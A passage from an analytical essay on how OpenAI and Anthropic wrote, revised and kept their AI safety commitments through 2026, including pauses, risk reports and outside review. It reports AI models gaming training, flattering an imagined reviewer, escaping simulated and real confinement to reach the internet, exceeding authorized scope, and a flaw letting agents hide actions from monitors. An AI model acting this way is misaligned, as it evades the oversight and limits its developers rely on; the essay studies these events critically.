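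The halt clause is harder to improve. OpenAI could promise to publish its Critical standard some weeks before resuming development. This would prevent a hasty, lenient standard, but it would also delay the company if the standard were good, when a delay might be very expensive. Unlike naming a committee, this would be a real sacrifice, but I think a short wait would be worth it because the clause applies only to dangers without precedent.

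Companies will resist even some of the changes that take little effort, since a precise sentence in a policy can now expose them to legal penalties. That risk is a reason to word policies carefully, but it is a weak excuse for not naming a committee, because a company can always comply with a sentence about its own organization.

After all these changes, the chief executive could still accept whatever risk remains. The biosecurity researcher cares most about that power, and removing it would have serious drawbacks. Whoever received it would have to judge the danger well, as the worked example showed, and nobody yet knows how often a real reviewer would be right.

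## What happened when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause?

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models, or delay releasing them, if its safeguards fell behind. It withdrew the promise in February 2026. Anthropic logs changes to its policy, so outsiders can see what it gave up and what it offered instead.

### The promise and its exceptions

The 2023 policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own safeguards. In a passage that Mowshowitz reproduces, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment" if it became able to build new models faster than it could protect them. The only exception for rivals, quoted by Williams and Freund, was for an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI would help to stop it. The company with the late filters could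 not have used this exception, because its rival is careless but not about to cause a global catastrophe.

Version 2.0, from October 2024, had a much broader exception. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that it would then add little to the danger. It would have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including from its own systems, and work hard to persuade the US government to regulate. The company with the late filters could probably have used this exception to launch in the same week as its rival. But Anthropic put the exception in a footnote. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the original policy in its executive summary as "a public commitment not to train or deploy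 models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

Anthropic also changed how it would decide when a pause was due. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), version 2.0 replaced fixed tests with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold, and dropped a numerical safety margin. In March 2025, version 2.1 dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time Anthropic had models at the current one. In May 2025, the month Anthropic put ASL-3 into effect, version 2.2 removed the requirement that ASL-3 security stop theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic gave plausible reasons for these changes, such as that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. But a pause depended more on the company's own judgement than it had in 2023.

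### What Anthropic offered instead

When Anthropic announced version 3.0, it attributed the change to a combination of the grey zone, a political climate hostile to regulation, and requirements at the higher safety levels that one company would find very hard to meet alone. It could have kept the pause commitment and defined those levels so loosely that it would always comply, but it thought this would undermine the levels' purpose.

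Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) therefore separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could help a novice make a known kind of chemical or biological weapon, Anthropic will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, whatever its rivals do. Under this policy, the company with the late filters would still have to provide them. It is less clear whether it would have to wait for them. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic does not say whether it would pause if it couldn't meet even these commitments.

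For more dangerous models, Anthropic promises much less than it recommends. If a model could help an expert team create a new kind of weapon, Anthropic thinks every developer should make misuse and theft difficult even for well-funded attackers, which would probably require the second-highest of RAND's security levels. Anthropic itself promises only to extend ASL-3-strength protections to more uses of the model and to advise policymakers about the threat. Williams and Freund describe this as a change of baseline. Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards that it could relax if rivals did not match them, and it now starts from weaker ones that it will strengthen if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. They also note that the new policy no longer covers radiological and nuclear weapons, and that Anthropic no longer has to make an affirmative case for safety once a model can do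 the work of an entry-level researcher.

In return, Anthropic promised to publish two new kinds of document. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for improving the company's safeguards. Anthropic calls these public goals rather than "hard commitments", but it will try not to lower one simply because it can't reach it. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, cover all the models on sale and any internal model that poses significantly greater risks. In each report, Anthropic must discuss whether it has crossed its thresholds, whether it meets its own recommendations for the industry, and why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. It must also admit when a model poses a significant risk, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous.

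Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, approve each report and any plans that depend on it. If the danger from rivals' models plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. The trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and appoint some of its directors. Anthropic's check is stronger than OpenAI's, where the chief executive can make the equivalent decision, though the board can reverse it. However, Anthropic's executives judge whether rivals played a major role, and Mowshowitz sees little reason to put much faith in the trust, given its membership and Anthropic's past actions.

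### When Anthropic would still have to wait

Anthropic kept a duty to delay in two situations, but only for models it calls highly capable. Version 3.0 defined these as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. The duty ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic must also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make the same kind of strong argument, and its own safeguards reduce risk less than theirs. If a competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

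Suppose Anthropic and three rivals are all about to build highly capable models. Two of the rivals have excellent safeguards and the third is careless. Anthropic has no duty to delay, because it has no clear lead and not every competitor is safe. It can also continue if it can't tell what its rivals are doing, because the duty that applies when it leads and the duty that applies when all competitors are safe both require clear or strong evidence about them. A model could also help experts create a new weapon without triggering either duty, since only a model that dramatically speeds up research counts as highly capable.

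Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic could previously lower its safeguards only if another company reached a threshold first, and is now willing to reach one first itself. His objection is right when companies are in a close race, as AI companies usually are.

None of the new measures is binding in the sense used earlier. The board can change the policy after consulting the trust, and a new version can take effect on the day Anthropic publishes it. But Anthropic worded some measures more firmly than others, and outsiders can check some of them.

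| Measure | How firm is the wording? | What can outsiders check? |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-3 protections | Firm, though the details may change | They can attack the filters but can't inspect most of the security |
| Industry-wide recommendations | An aspiration | Whether Anthropic admits to falling short |
| Roadmap goals | Public targets that Anthropic may change | The dates, but Anthropic grades the results |
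| Risk Reports | Firm on timing and topics | Whether a report appears and is well argued, but rarely the evidence behind it |
| Board and trust approval | Firm, once executives decide that it applies | Nothing, unless Anthropic discloses the decision |
| Delay when clearly ahead | Firm, if Anthropic finds that it is ahead | Very little |
| Delay to match safe rivals | Firm, if Anthropic finds that every rival is safe | Very little |
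| Matching a rival's better safeguard | "A significant effort" | Whether Anthropic adopts a safeguard that a rival has described |

The legislator from the earlier sections gets something useful from the Risk Reports, but the biosecurity researcher cares most about the duties to delay, which are neither binding nor checkable.

### Four revisions in five months

Anthropic revised the new policy four times between April and July 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), published on 2 April, added that the company "would strongly consider pausing" even where neither duty to delay applied. That is a statement of intent, and Anthropic called the changes mostly clarifications. Version 3.1 also dropped a small safeguard: version 3.0 had required "separate internal reviewers" to criticize each Risk Report, while version 3.1 requires only internal feedback.

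Version 3.2, from 29 April, gave the trust the power to request an external review of a Risk Report even when the policy doesn't otherwise require one. Anthropic also now needs the trust's approval to choose the reviewers.

On 26 May, version 3.3 redefined the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Previously, a model crossed it by significantly helping, for example, a moderately resourced team with expert support to make a weapon that could do far more damage than Covid-19. Now a model crosses it if it can replace one of the few hundred leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit, and the potential damage need only be comparable to that of Covid-19. Because Anthropic raised the level of help required but lowered the level of harm, an outsider can't easily tell whether the new threshold is stricter.

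Version 3.4, from 8 July, is the last of the nine versions on METR's list. It requires Anthropic to disclose when it has removed something from a public Risk Report. But the company must now show the full report to at least 200 employees, instead of everyone with regular clearance. Other staff get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic said it had grown and that some of the information was too sensitive to share so widely. Fewer employees will be able to notice if the public version leaves out something important.

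The most consequential changes were to the threshold for automated AI research, because it determines which models count as highly capable. Both duties to delay and compulsory external review depend on it. Under version 3.1, a model crossed the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress became twice as fast as it would have been without AI's help. For the second condition, version 3.4 also requires progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate Anthropic had seen before AI contributed much.

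This can make a large difference. Suppose AI systems used to improve ninefold a year on some measure. Other sources of progress have since slowed, so the figure would now be threefold without AI's help, but with it the figure is still ninefold. Anthropic defines doubling the rate as fitting two years' progress into one, which here means 3 × 3 = 9. Under version 3.1, Anthropic could have concluded that it had crossed the threshold. Under version 3.4, yearly improvement would also have to reach 9 × 9 = 81, so Anthropic would be far from the threshold. Anthropic's reason is that progress may continue steadily if AI merely offsets a slowdown, whereas the threshold is meant to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement. That is a sensible way to define a take-off, but it means AI could account for half of all progress without triggering either duty to delay.

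### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said he didn't think the company was making "any kind of U-turn". The written policy partly supports him. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, the board approved the change, and the company announced the change before reaching the higher safety levels.

Anthropic's staff had described a firmer commitment. In a 2023 discussion that Mowshowitz reproduces, a critic complained that the policy did not make clear "under what conditions it would actually pause". Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the critic clearly hadn't read it. He quoted the sentence about pausing and said the security requirements could trigger a pause on their own. He also cited a commitment that, by the time the company reached ASL-3, it would develop conditions for halting beyond that level. He called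 such criticisms "exceedingly lazy takes". Oliver Habryka quoted the exchange after the 2026 revision and said that, in his experience, answers like this were routine.

Hubinger responded that he had been correcting a claim about the text. The policy did state where the lines were, and he had not said that Anthropic would never move them. His colleague Drake Thomas also thought the quotation was a bad example, but expected that employees had used the policy to dismiss critics on other occasions.

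Hubinger's defence fits the sentence he quoted, but it doesn't fit the question very well. The critic wanted to know when Anthropic would "actually" pause, and a full answer would have included the possibility that Anthropic would change the policy first. The ASL-3 commitment Hubinger cited also seems to be the one Anthropic dropped in version 2.1, less than two months before it put ASL-3 into effect.

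He may well have believed what he wrote. He predicted a substantial chance that the policy would force Anthropic to pause. Habryka set up a prediction market on whether it would, and by April 2026 the market's probability had fallen to about zero. Habryka doubts that anyone misled the senior employees who spoke this way, since they had helped to draft the policy and benefited from its reputation. But an outsider who relied on an employee who was sincere and wrong was no better off than if the employee had been insincere.

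Thomas's account is more damaging to Anthropic because he thinks version 3.0 is an improvement. He wrote that the early versions left it unclear what a commitment was. In his view, much of the first version's text and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 gave "a much more ironclad view" than the new policy does. He thought this showed poor judgement and included himself in the criticism. He also said that staff had access to early discussions of something like version 3.0 in January 2025. Anthropic published two more versions that spring, and the summary of the second still described a commitment not to train or deploy without adequate safeguards. Mowshowitz confirmed that the board approved the change only "very recently", but people inside the company knew the promise was in doubt about a year before readers of the policy did.

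Anthropic followed its written rules for changing the policy, but it broke a promise that some of its employees had made in its name.

Breaking the commitment may still have been the right decision. Habryka calls the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he also thinks people who break promises should be held accountable. He would like Anthropic to stop scaling and campaign for a general pause, but he doesn't think it should stop merely because it once said it would. Mowshowitz largely agrees, and says essentially nobody wants Anthropic to pause senselessly just to keep its word. He thanks the company for admitting the change early, since a quiet revision just before a launch would have been worse. Neither sees this as a reason to believe Anthropic's next promise.

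That loss of trust soon showed when Thomas wrote that Anthropic was now "committed" to reporting on its internal models, and Habryka objected to the word and suggested "intending". According to Mowshowitz, Karnofsky treats the angry reaction to the revision as another reason to avoid hard commitments. Mowshowitz replies that the prospect of anger had enforced those commitments. In the economists' terms, the anger is the penalty for breaking a promise, and it only deters a company that still wants people to believe its promises.

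### GovAI's three options

Williams and Freund at first reacted rather negatively to version 3.0. They feared that without the pause commitment, Anthropic was more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after considering what else the company could have done.

Anthropic could have kept its promise and paused when its safeguards weren't ready, but it would then have fallen behind other developers and, in its own view, lost its ability to do safety research. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, but, as described earlier, it would have been tempted to understate the risk it was adding. Or it could have dropped the promise openly, explained why, and offered something in return. They prefer this third option because they think it is better to be honest about constraints than to leave commitments in place that a company won't follow.

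They also thought Anthropic had given up less than it seemed. They had never thought the company was likely to pause, and the exception had always made the promise conditional. Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard. They valued the Risk Reports because no other frontier developer explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way or covered internal models as well as public ones.

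Their comparison is persuasive about honesty, but dropping the promise doesn't remove the temptation they describe. Under version 3.0, Anthropic can still justify a launch by arguing that it adds little to the danger from rivals. The board and the trust must now approve a report that relies heavily on this argument, and Anthropic must explain how it compares with its competitors and what it has done to encourage regulation. These requirements make a bad argument easier to spot, but the same people still have a reason to make one.

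The comparison also relies on Anthropic's account of what a pause would do. Williams and Freund agree that one company can't solve the problem alone, but they think this gives Anthropic a reason to push harder for regulation than it has. They also worry that other companies will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own policies without publishing anything in return. Anthropic would still mostly be "grading its own homework", and they say their final verdict will depend on how it carries out the policy and how other developers respond.

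In a second post, Mowshowitz judges the new policy on its merits and calls it "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He notes that Anthropic's recommendations for the industry describe what it would take to keep everyone safe. If Anthropic does less than it recommends, by its own account it isn't doing enough. Anthropic would probably accept this, since it says it cannot guarantee the safety of the most advanced systems by itself, but that is an uncomfortable position for a company that is helping to build them.

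### What the new measures have produced

Anthropic published its first Risk Report with the new policy in February 2026, and in it compared its internal models with its public ones. The old policy had not produced this information. Charles Foster, whom Mowshowitz quotes, knew of no frontier developer that had explicitly made such a comparison before.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes a detailed argument, based on eight claims, about whether its models might act against the company. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that a model has severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. If a model did, Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Readers can see from these two claims that the case for safety depends mostly on the models being well behaved, and much less on the company's ability to contain one that isn't.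 Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong, such as models being better at noticing tests than it believes or suddenly acquiring dangerous abilities as they grow.

This is the kind of candour Karnofsky hoped for. But he also wanted Risk Reports to differ from safety cases, whose writers know the conclusion they need. This part of the report looks much like a safety case. Its main claims, which may all be true, are that various risks are low, unlikely, or under control. An outsider would learn more about Anthropic's honesty from a report in which the company found a serious risk and had to defend going ahead.

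The Roadmap has produced at least one clear result. In February Anthropic set a goal of finding ways past its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. It had only "moderate confidence" of succeeding by 1 January 2027. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it finished on 6 October 2026. It built an automated system and compared the system's findings with those from bounties it ran on its biological weapons filters between April and September. Anthropic keeps the original wording of the goal online, so anyone can check that it didn't make the goal easier.

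This is some evidence for Karnofsky's view that people work well towards a difficult but achievable target, even without the threat of a halt. But it is only one goal, and Anthropic chose it, did the work and judged the result. The goal was to get better at finding weaknesses, which helps only if the company then fixes them. A goal that required Anthropic to give up revenue would have been harder to meet.

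The policy faced a harder test in November. Anthropic had activated part of it shortly before its stock-market flotation, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish summary of a Financial Times report. At the time, the Future of Life Institute was criticizing the company for racing towards AI that can build itself. If Anthropic had crossed the threshold for automated research, the policy's duties to delay could apply for the first time, but a second-hand summary is weak evidence that it had.

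On 30 November, chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Eadicicco (2026) reported the announcement for CNN in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. In April, Mowshowitz had predicted that Anthropic would use its rivals' behaviour as an excuse to go ahead whenever waiting was expensive. He promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if the company ever paused for an extended period at a significant cost to itself. Whether he has to admit this depends on how long the pause lasts and how much business Anthropic loses.

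## Do companies keep their promises, and do they stop without one?

Anthropic's pause commitment was one promise by one company, so it doesn't show how often AI companies keep their promises. The broadest evidence concerns eight voluntary commitments to the White House, which slightly predate the first safety policy. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made them in July 2023. Eight more signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Among other things, the companies promised to attack their own models in search of dangerous behaviour, share what they learned about risks, and protect their model weights.

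### Sixteen companies and thirty questions

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all sixteen signatories on 30 yes-or-no questions based on the commitments, such as whether a company had a program for detecting insider threats. A company got a point for each question if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised. Two of the researchers independently answered every question for every company, agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 answers, and settled the rest with their colleagues.

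The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent, then Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple scored lowest with 13. The first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45. The early signatories had a little longer to publish something, but both groups had more than 15 months, so the researchers suspected that the early signatories' business practices fitted the promises better. If so, a high score may be weak evidence that making the promise changed anything.

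The results also varied with the type of promise.

| Commitment | Average score | A detail behind the score |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 92% | Half the companies made no such models, and most got the points anyway |
| Public reporting | 64% | Every company described what its models could do |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they empowered their trust and safety teams |
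| Sharing information | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government |
| Attacking their own models | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered all the listed risks |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company got the point for helping citizens understand AI |
| Rewarding outsiders who report weaknesses | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
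| Protecting model weights | 23% | At least ten companies scored zero |

Wang and colleagues also give the last average as 17 per cent. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, which gets zero in their text but full marks in their table. On either figure, the companies did worst on a promise that matters a great deal for catastrophic risk. All of them got the point for describing their models' abilities, which they would want to do anyway to attract customers.

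A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company had kept its promise, which doesn't show that the company broke it. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, nobody had promised to publish such evidence. A company with excellent security that kept quiet about it would get the same score as a company with none. The researchers reply that for each security question, at least one company met it publicly, so the others could probably say more without helping thieves. That is a good argument for more disclosure, but we still can't tell which of the silent companies had good security.

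The scores can also be too generous. The researchers gave credit for a constructive step even when a company's other conduct contradicted it. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some of the abuse. The researchers also relied only on what companies said about themselves, so a false statement could have earned a point. The 53 per cent is best understood as the share of promises for which companies offered some evidence, and the share they kept could be higher or lower.

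### Can an outsider settle a dispute?

Some companies said they had kept promises, but the researchers thought they hadn't shown it. The White House commitments invited companies to include "AI systems in their existing bug bounty programs", which pay outsiders for finding security flaws. Salesforce counted its program as keeping this promise, but the researchers gave it no point because it hadn't specified that the program covered its AI systems. Outsiders couldn't tell whether it did, though Salesforce could have clarified this in one sentence.

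Meta's case was different because nobody disputed the facts. Meta said it had kept its promise to share information because it had published material about its models' abilities and limits. Wang and colleagues counted only information that companies shared beyond what they published, and gave Meta points for information sharing on other grounds. The White House had never said what would be enough to keep the promise, so more evidence about Meta wouldn't have settled whether it had done so.

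A more serious dispute concerned Anthropic's safety levels. In its 2023 policy, the company defined the first levels and committed "to define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3, and so on". In May 2025, it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. The same day, the journalist Garrison Lovely reported in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (Lovely, 2025) that the policy then in force did not define ASL-4, although Anthropic said it had ruled out that the model needed that level of protection.

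An Anthropic spokesperson told Lovely that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 version, which had changed how the levels worked. After he published the article, the company added that its current policy did set capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely answered that the original promise also covered "warning sign evaluations", the tests that would show a model was getting close to a threshold, and that the new policy didn't include them in the detail first promised. When he suggested that Anthropic could change its commitments at any time, the spokesperson disagreed and cited its revision procedure, which requires board approval.

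An outsider could settle most of this from public documents. Anthropic had published both versions of its policy and a marked-up copy showing the change. But it didn't flag the change in its main version history, and even Lovely had to amend his article to mention the marked-up copy. The documents show that Anthropic was following its current policy but had not done what it promised in 2023. A survey that checked the company only against its current policy would have found no breach.

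A reader of the article asked whether Anthropic technically had to fulfill the promise yet, since it had applied the ASL-3 protections only as a precaution. No outsider could answer that, because Anthropic itself hadn't determined whether the model needed the protections.

Lovely also looked into a promise about who controls Anthropic. In 2024, TIME reported, citing the company's general counsel and incorporation documents, that the Long-Term Benefit Trust would appoint three of Anthropic's five directors by November of that year. Six months after that deadline, Anthropic's website listed only four directors. The company hadn't answered Lovely's question about this when he published. Readers could see that a seat was empty, but they would have needed to know who appointed each of the four directors to tell how far the trust had fallen short.

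These disputes are easier to settle when the promise has a date or a fixed text. They also depend on who can demand an answer. For example, Fortune (2026) reported on a dispute under California law in which a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex.

### The stops of 2026

We can judge a company by whether it keeps its written promises, and also by whether it stops when it is free to continue. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work, mostly after their models accessed computer systems without permission during tests or training.

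| What the company stopped | Did a published policy require it? | What prompted it | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic undid three days of training in February | No | Signs that the model was gaming its training | A restart from an earlier copy, with changed training tasks |
| Anthropic froze changes to its training environments in April, for about a month | No | Flawed environments were arriving faster than staff could vet them | A rebuilt system, in which each repaired environment needed fresh approval |
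| OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in the summer | No | The July incident | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI paused part of its work on Astra from 7 August | In part | Signs that Astra might be at the Critical level | OpenAI's finding that each activity met its new controls |
| Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations and some training environments in the summer | No | The summer's incidents | New rules for testers and new monitoring |
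| OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for 11 days in September | Unclear | A research model got limited internet access | Repairs, after OpenAI's own agents attacked its defences |
| OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in the autumn | Unclear | The need for more time to meet its safety standards | Unclear |

A written promise had the most influence in the case of Astra. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a halt clause that applies until the company has specified safeguards, and it also requires extra protection during the development of any model forecast to reach the Critical level. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, that it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the framework required OpenAI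 to slow down.

OpenAI slowed down but didn't halt, pausing only the activities that didn't yet meet its stricter security controls. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that some training and testing of Astra met the controls, while a significant number of other activities were still on hold.

Outsiders can't tell from the clause and OpenAI's announcements whether that was enough, because the answer depends on when OpenAI wrote its standard for Critical models, which they can't see. OpenAI listed its new controls in the same announcement as its doubts about Astra, so it could argue that it had specified the safeguards and didn't have to halt. A critic could answer that OpenAI was still putting those controls in place and hadn't called them its standard for Critical models. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra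 was Critical in the same post in which it judged the safeguards good enough for release, so it had never publicly confirmed having a Critical model without also claiming to have suitable safeguards.

The two-week pause is better evidence for discretion. It followed the July incident, in which Astra took no part, and OpenAI had not placed any other model at the Critical level. If safeguards weren't working as expected, the framework required OpenAI only to check the evidence and review the safeguards. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, still presented the pause as a promise kept. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes him as saying that the company had always said it would act "if we felt that model capabilities were outstripping" safety. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a company had broken a promise that depends on the company's own judgment.

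Anthropic had already dropped its general promise to pause, and its policy didn't cover flawed training environments. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that over the summer the company nevertheless paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks while it built a program to detect models trying to escape. Some of the environments were still waiting for review at the end of August. Anthropic also stopped outside groups from running cyber evaluations of its unreleased models. This was a sensible response to incidents in such evaluations, but it temporarily reduced outside checking.

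The case most like our example of the late filters is GPT-6.1 Astra, a model OpenAI had planned to sell but held back. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). OpenAI's framework forbids releasing a High or Critical model whose safeguards don't "sufficiently minimize" the risk, so the company may have been following its policy, or it may just have decided to wait. OpenAI wrote in November that it holds back models like this one when it needs more time to meet its safety standards, but only the company knows how far this one was from meeting them.

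### Who decided, and who could check?

When OpenAI and Anthropic announced the summer's pauses, they wrote "we" and didn't name the person or committee that had made each decision. Accounts of OpenAI's safety staff also conflicted. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, while OpenAI said that the team remained, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). If nobody outside knows who stopped the work, it's hard to tell whether the safety staff prevailed over reluctant executives or the executives acted by themselves. The difference matters because the safety staff might lose the argument next time.

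Outsiders also had little way to confirm the pauses. The groups that evaluated Anthropic's models would have noticed that their own tests had stopped, but they couldn't see its training. In mid-August, Anthropic said it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios contrasted this with OpenAI's decision to pause some of its work. Two weeks later, Anthropic revealed it had paused some training environments for several weeks since the incidents. Judging by the dates, that pause was probably under way while the press was describing Anthropic as the company that wasn't pausing. Both of Anthropic's statements can be true, because pausing some environments isn't the same as pausing a model. But outsiders had no way to know that their comparison of the two companies was wrong.

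The decision to resume was no easier to check. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says that OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and announced this on 23 October. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems, reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed everything that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified the fixes. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* notes that Anthropic had restarted its outside evaluations while an independent review by METR was still being planned.

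### Stopping without a rule

These episodes show that a company may stop even when no rule requires it to. The best examples are Anthropic's actions in February and April, because they came before the summer's incidents and nobody outside was asking for them. In February, Anthropic's staff noticed that a model in training was addressing notes to "the reviewer" even on tasks where nobody had mentioned one. They discarded three days of training and changed the environments. During the freeze in April, they flagged more than a tenth of the environments in use and repaired them before putting them back. Around the same time, the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features.

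Anthropic also tested whether such environments could do harm by training a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating, then putting it through simulated cybersecurity tests. The model tended to break out of its simulated confinement and attack other simulated systems, and none of the company's ordinary models behaved as badly. This result supports the decision to clean up the environments, but it can't show how much harm the freeze prevented, because the experiment used a concentrated set of the worst environments.

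A rule written in 2023 would probably not have covered these cases. A threshold for weapons advice, for example, would have missed a model that had learned to flatter an imaginary reviewer. The staff also stopped only the work that worried them, which was much less disruptive than stopping everything. Karnofsky wants companies to have room for this kind of judgement, and the staff used it well in these cases.

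But in February and April Anthropic gave up little compared with an eight-week delay to a launch. Losing three days of training is a minor setback, and a freeze on changes to training environments doesn't keep a finished product from customers. The longer summer pauses came after incidents, when both companies were under scrutiny and preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI had also recently lost several senior safety people, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without a pause. The pause could still have been sincere, but OpenAI's leaders had reasons to stop that might be missing next time.

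An incident is also a bad trigger, because by then the harm may have happened. Anthropic later admitted that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe. That is a problem for discretion, since people can't judge a danger they haven't noticed, but a rule that relied on the same checks would have failed too. A rule that required safeguards before the checks found anything wrong might have helped, though it would also have caused some unnecessary delay.

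Even when checks find a problem, people may explain it away. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed its automated warnings about training environments as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use too long. Karnofsky worried about this kind of small bias towards the convenient answer under the old policy, but these reviewers showed it even though they weren't facing a compulsory pause.

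### Setting the terms of return

Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, told reporters in August that the paused work would wait for "as long as it takes" to meet the company's requirements, according to Business Today. OpenAI was still writing those requirements itself. When it judged Astra ready for release, it reported that the model had refused 91.5 per cent of requests in tests of attempts to get forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59 per cent for an earlier model. The remaining attempts would not necessarily succeed, because refusals are only one layer of protection. But OpenAI had not specified in its framework what figure would be enough. If it had published a target in July, outsiders could have judged its September decision against that target instead of relying on the company's own satisfaction with the result.

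OpenAI's judgement in August soon looked doubtful. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August, after putting its new security requirements in place. Just over three weeks later, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused again. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the same run was involved. During the second pause, agents that OpenAI had told to attack its defences escaped confinement and reached the live internet, so the August requirements had left serious gaps.

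The second pause seems to have been more thorough. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes a training environment without internet access and a large campaign of attacks on it. But the company concluded only that it had found no route to the internet that its agents could "trivially exploit" without the monitors noticing, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That doesn't rule out a difficult route, or an easy one that the monitors would notice. The company may be right that this is safe enough, but an independent reviewer would want to ask what it meant by "trivially".

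Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the August pause a positive sign. She argued that pacing development means giving companies "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, whether they choose to or have to, rather than setting a fixed delay. A fixed delay would be arbitrary, since eight weeks might be far too long for one repair and too short for another. But the company decides how much time is enough, and every extra week costs it money.

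OpenAI turned some of its judgement into a rule. Under the monitoring system it introduced in August, a likely breach of a critical security boundary sends an alarm to the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity, without having to persuade the chief executive first. This rule is easier to keep than a promise to halt all development, because each pause affects only one activity and staff have less reason to explain the alarm away. But OpenAI can still change the rule, and outsiders can't see how often the teams follow it.

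Nor can anyone calculate how often these companies stop when they should. Suppose one company receives five serious warnings in a year, another receives forty, and each stops after four. If each publishes four posts about its pauses, they look equally careful. To tell them apart, an outsider would need to know when each decided to carry on. Some of those decisions appear in Anthropic's Risk Reports and in OpenAI's explanations of its major launches, but a decision to let a training run continue overnight usually doesn't appear anywhere. Outsiders learned about the three days of training that Anthropic discarded in February only because the company described them six months later. If its staff had noticed the same signs and kept going, the company would have had much less reason to tell anyone.

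## Can outside checking make flexibility acceptable?

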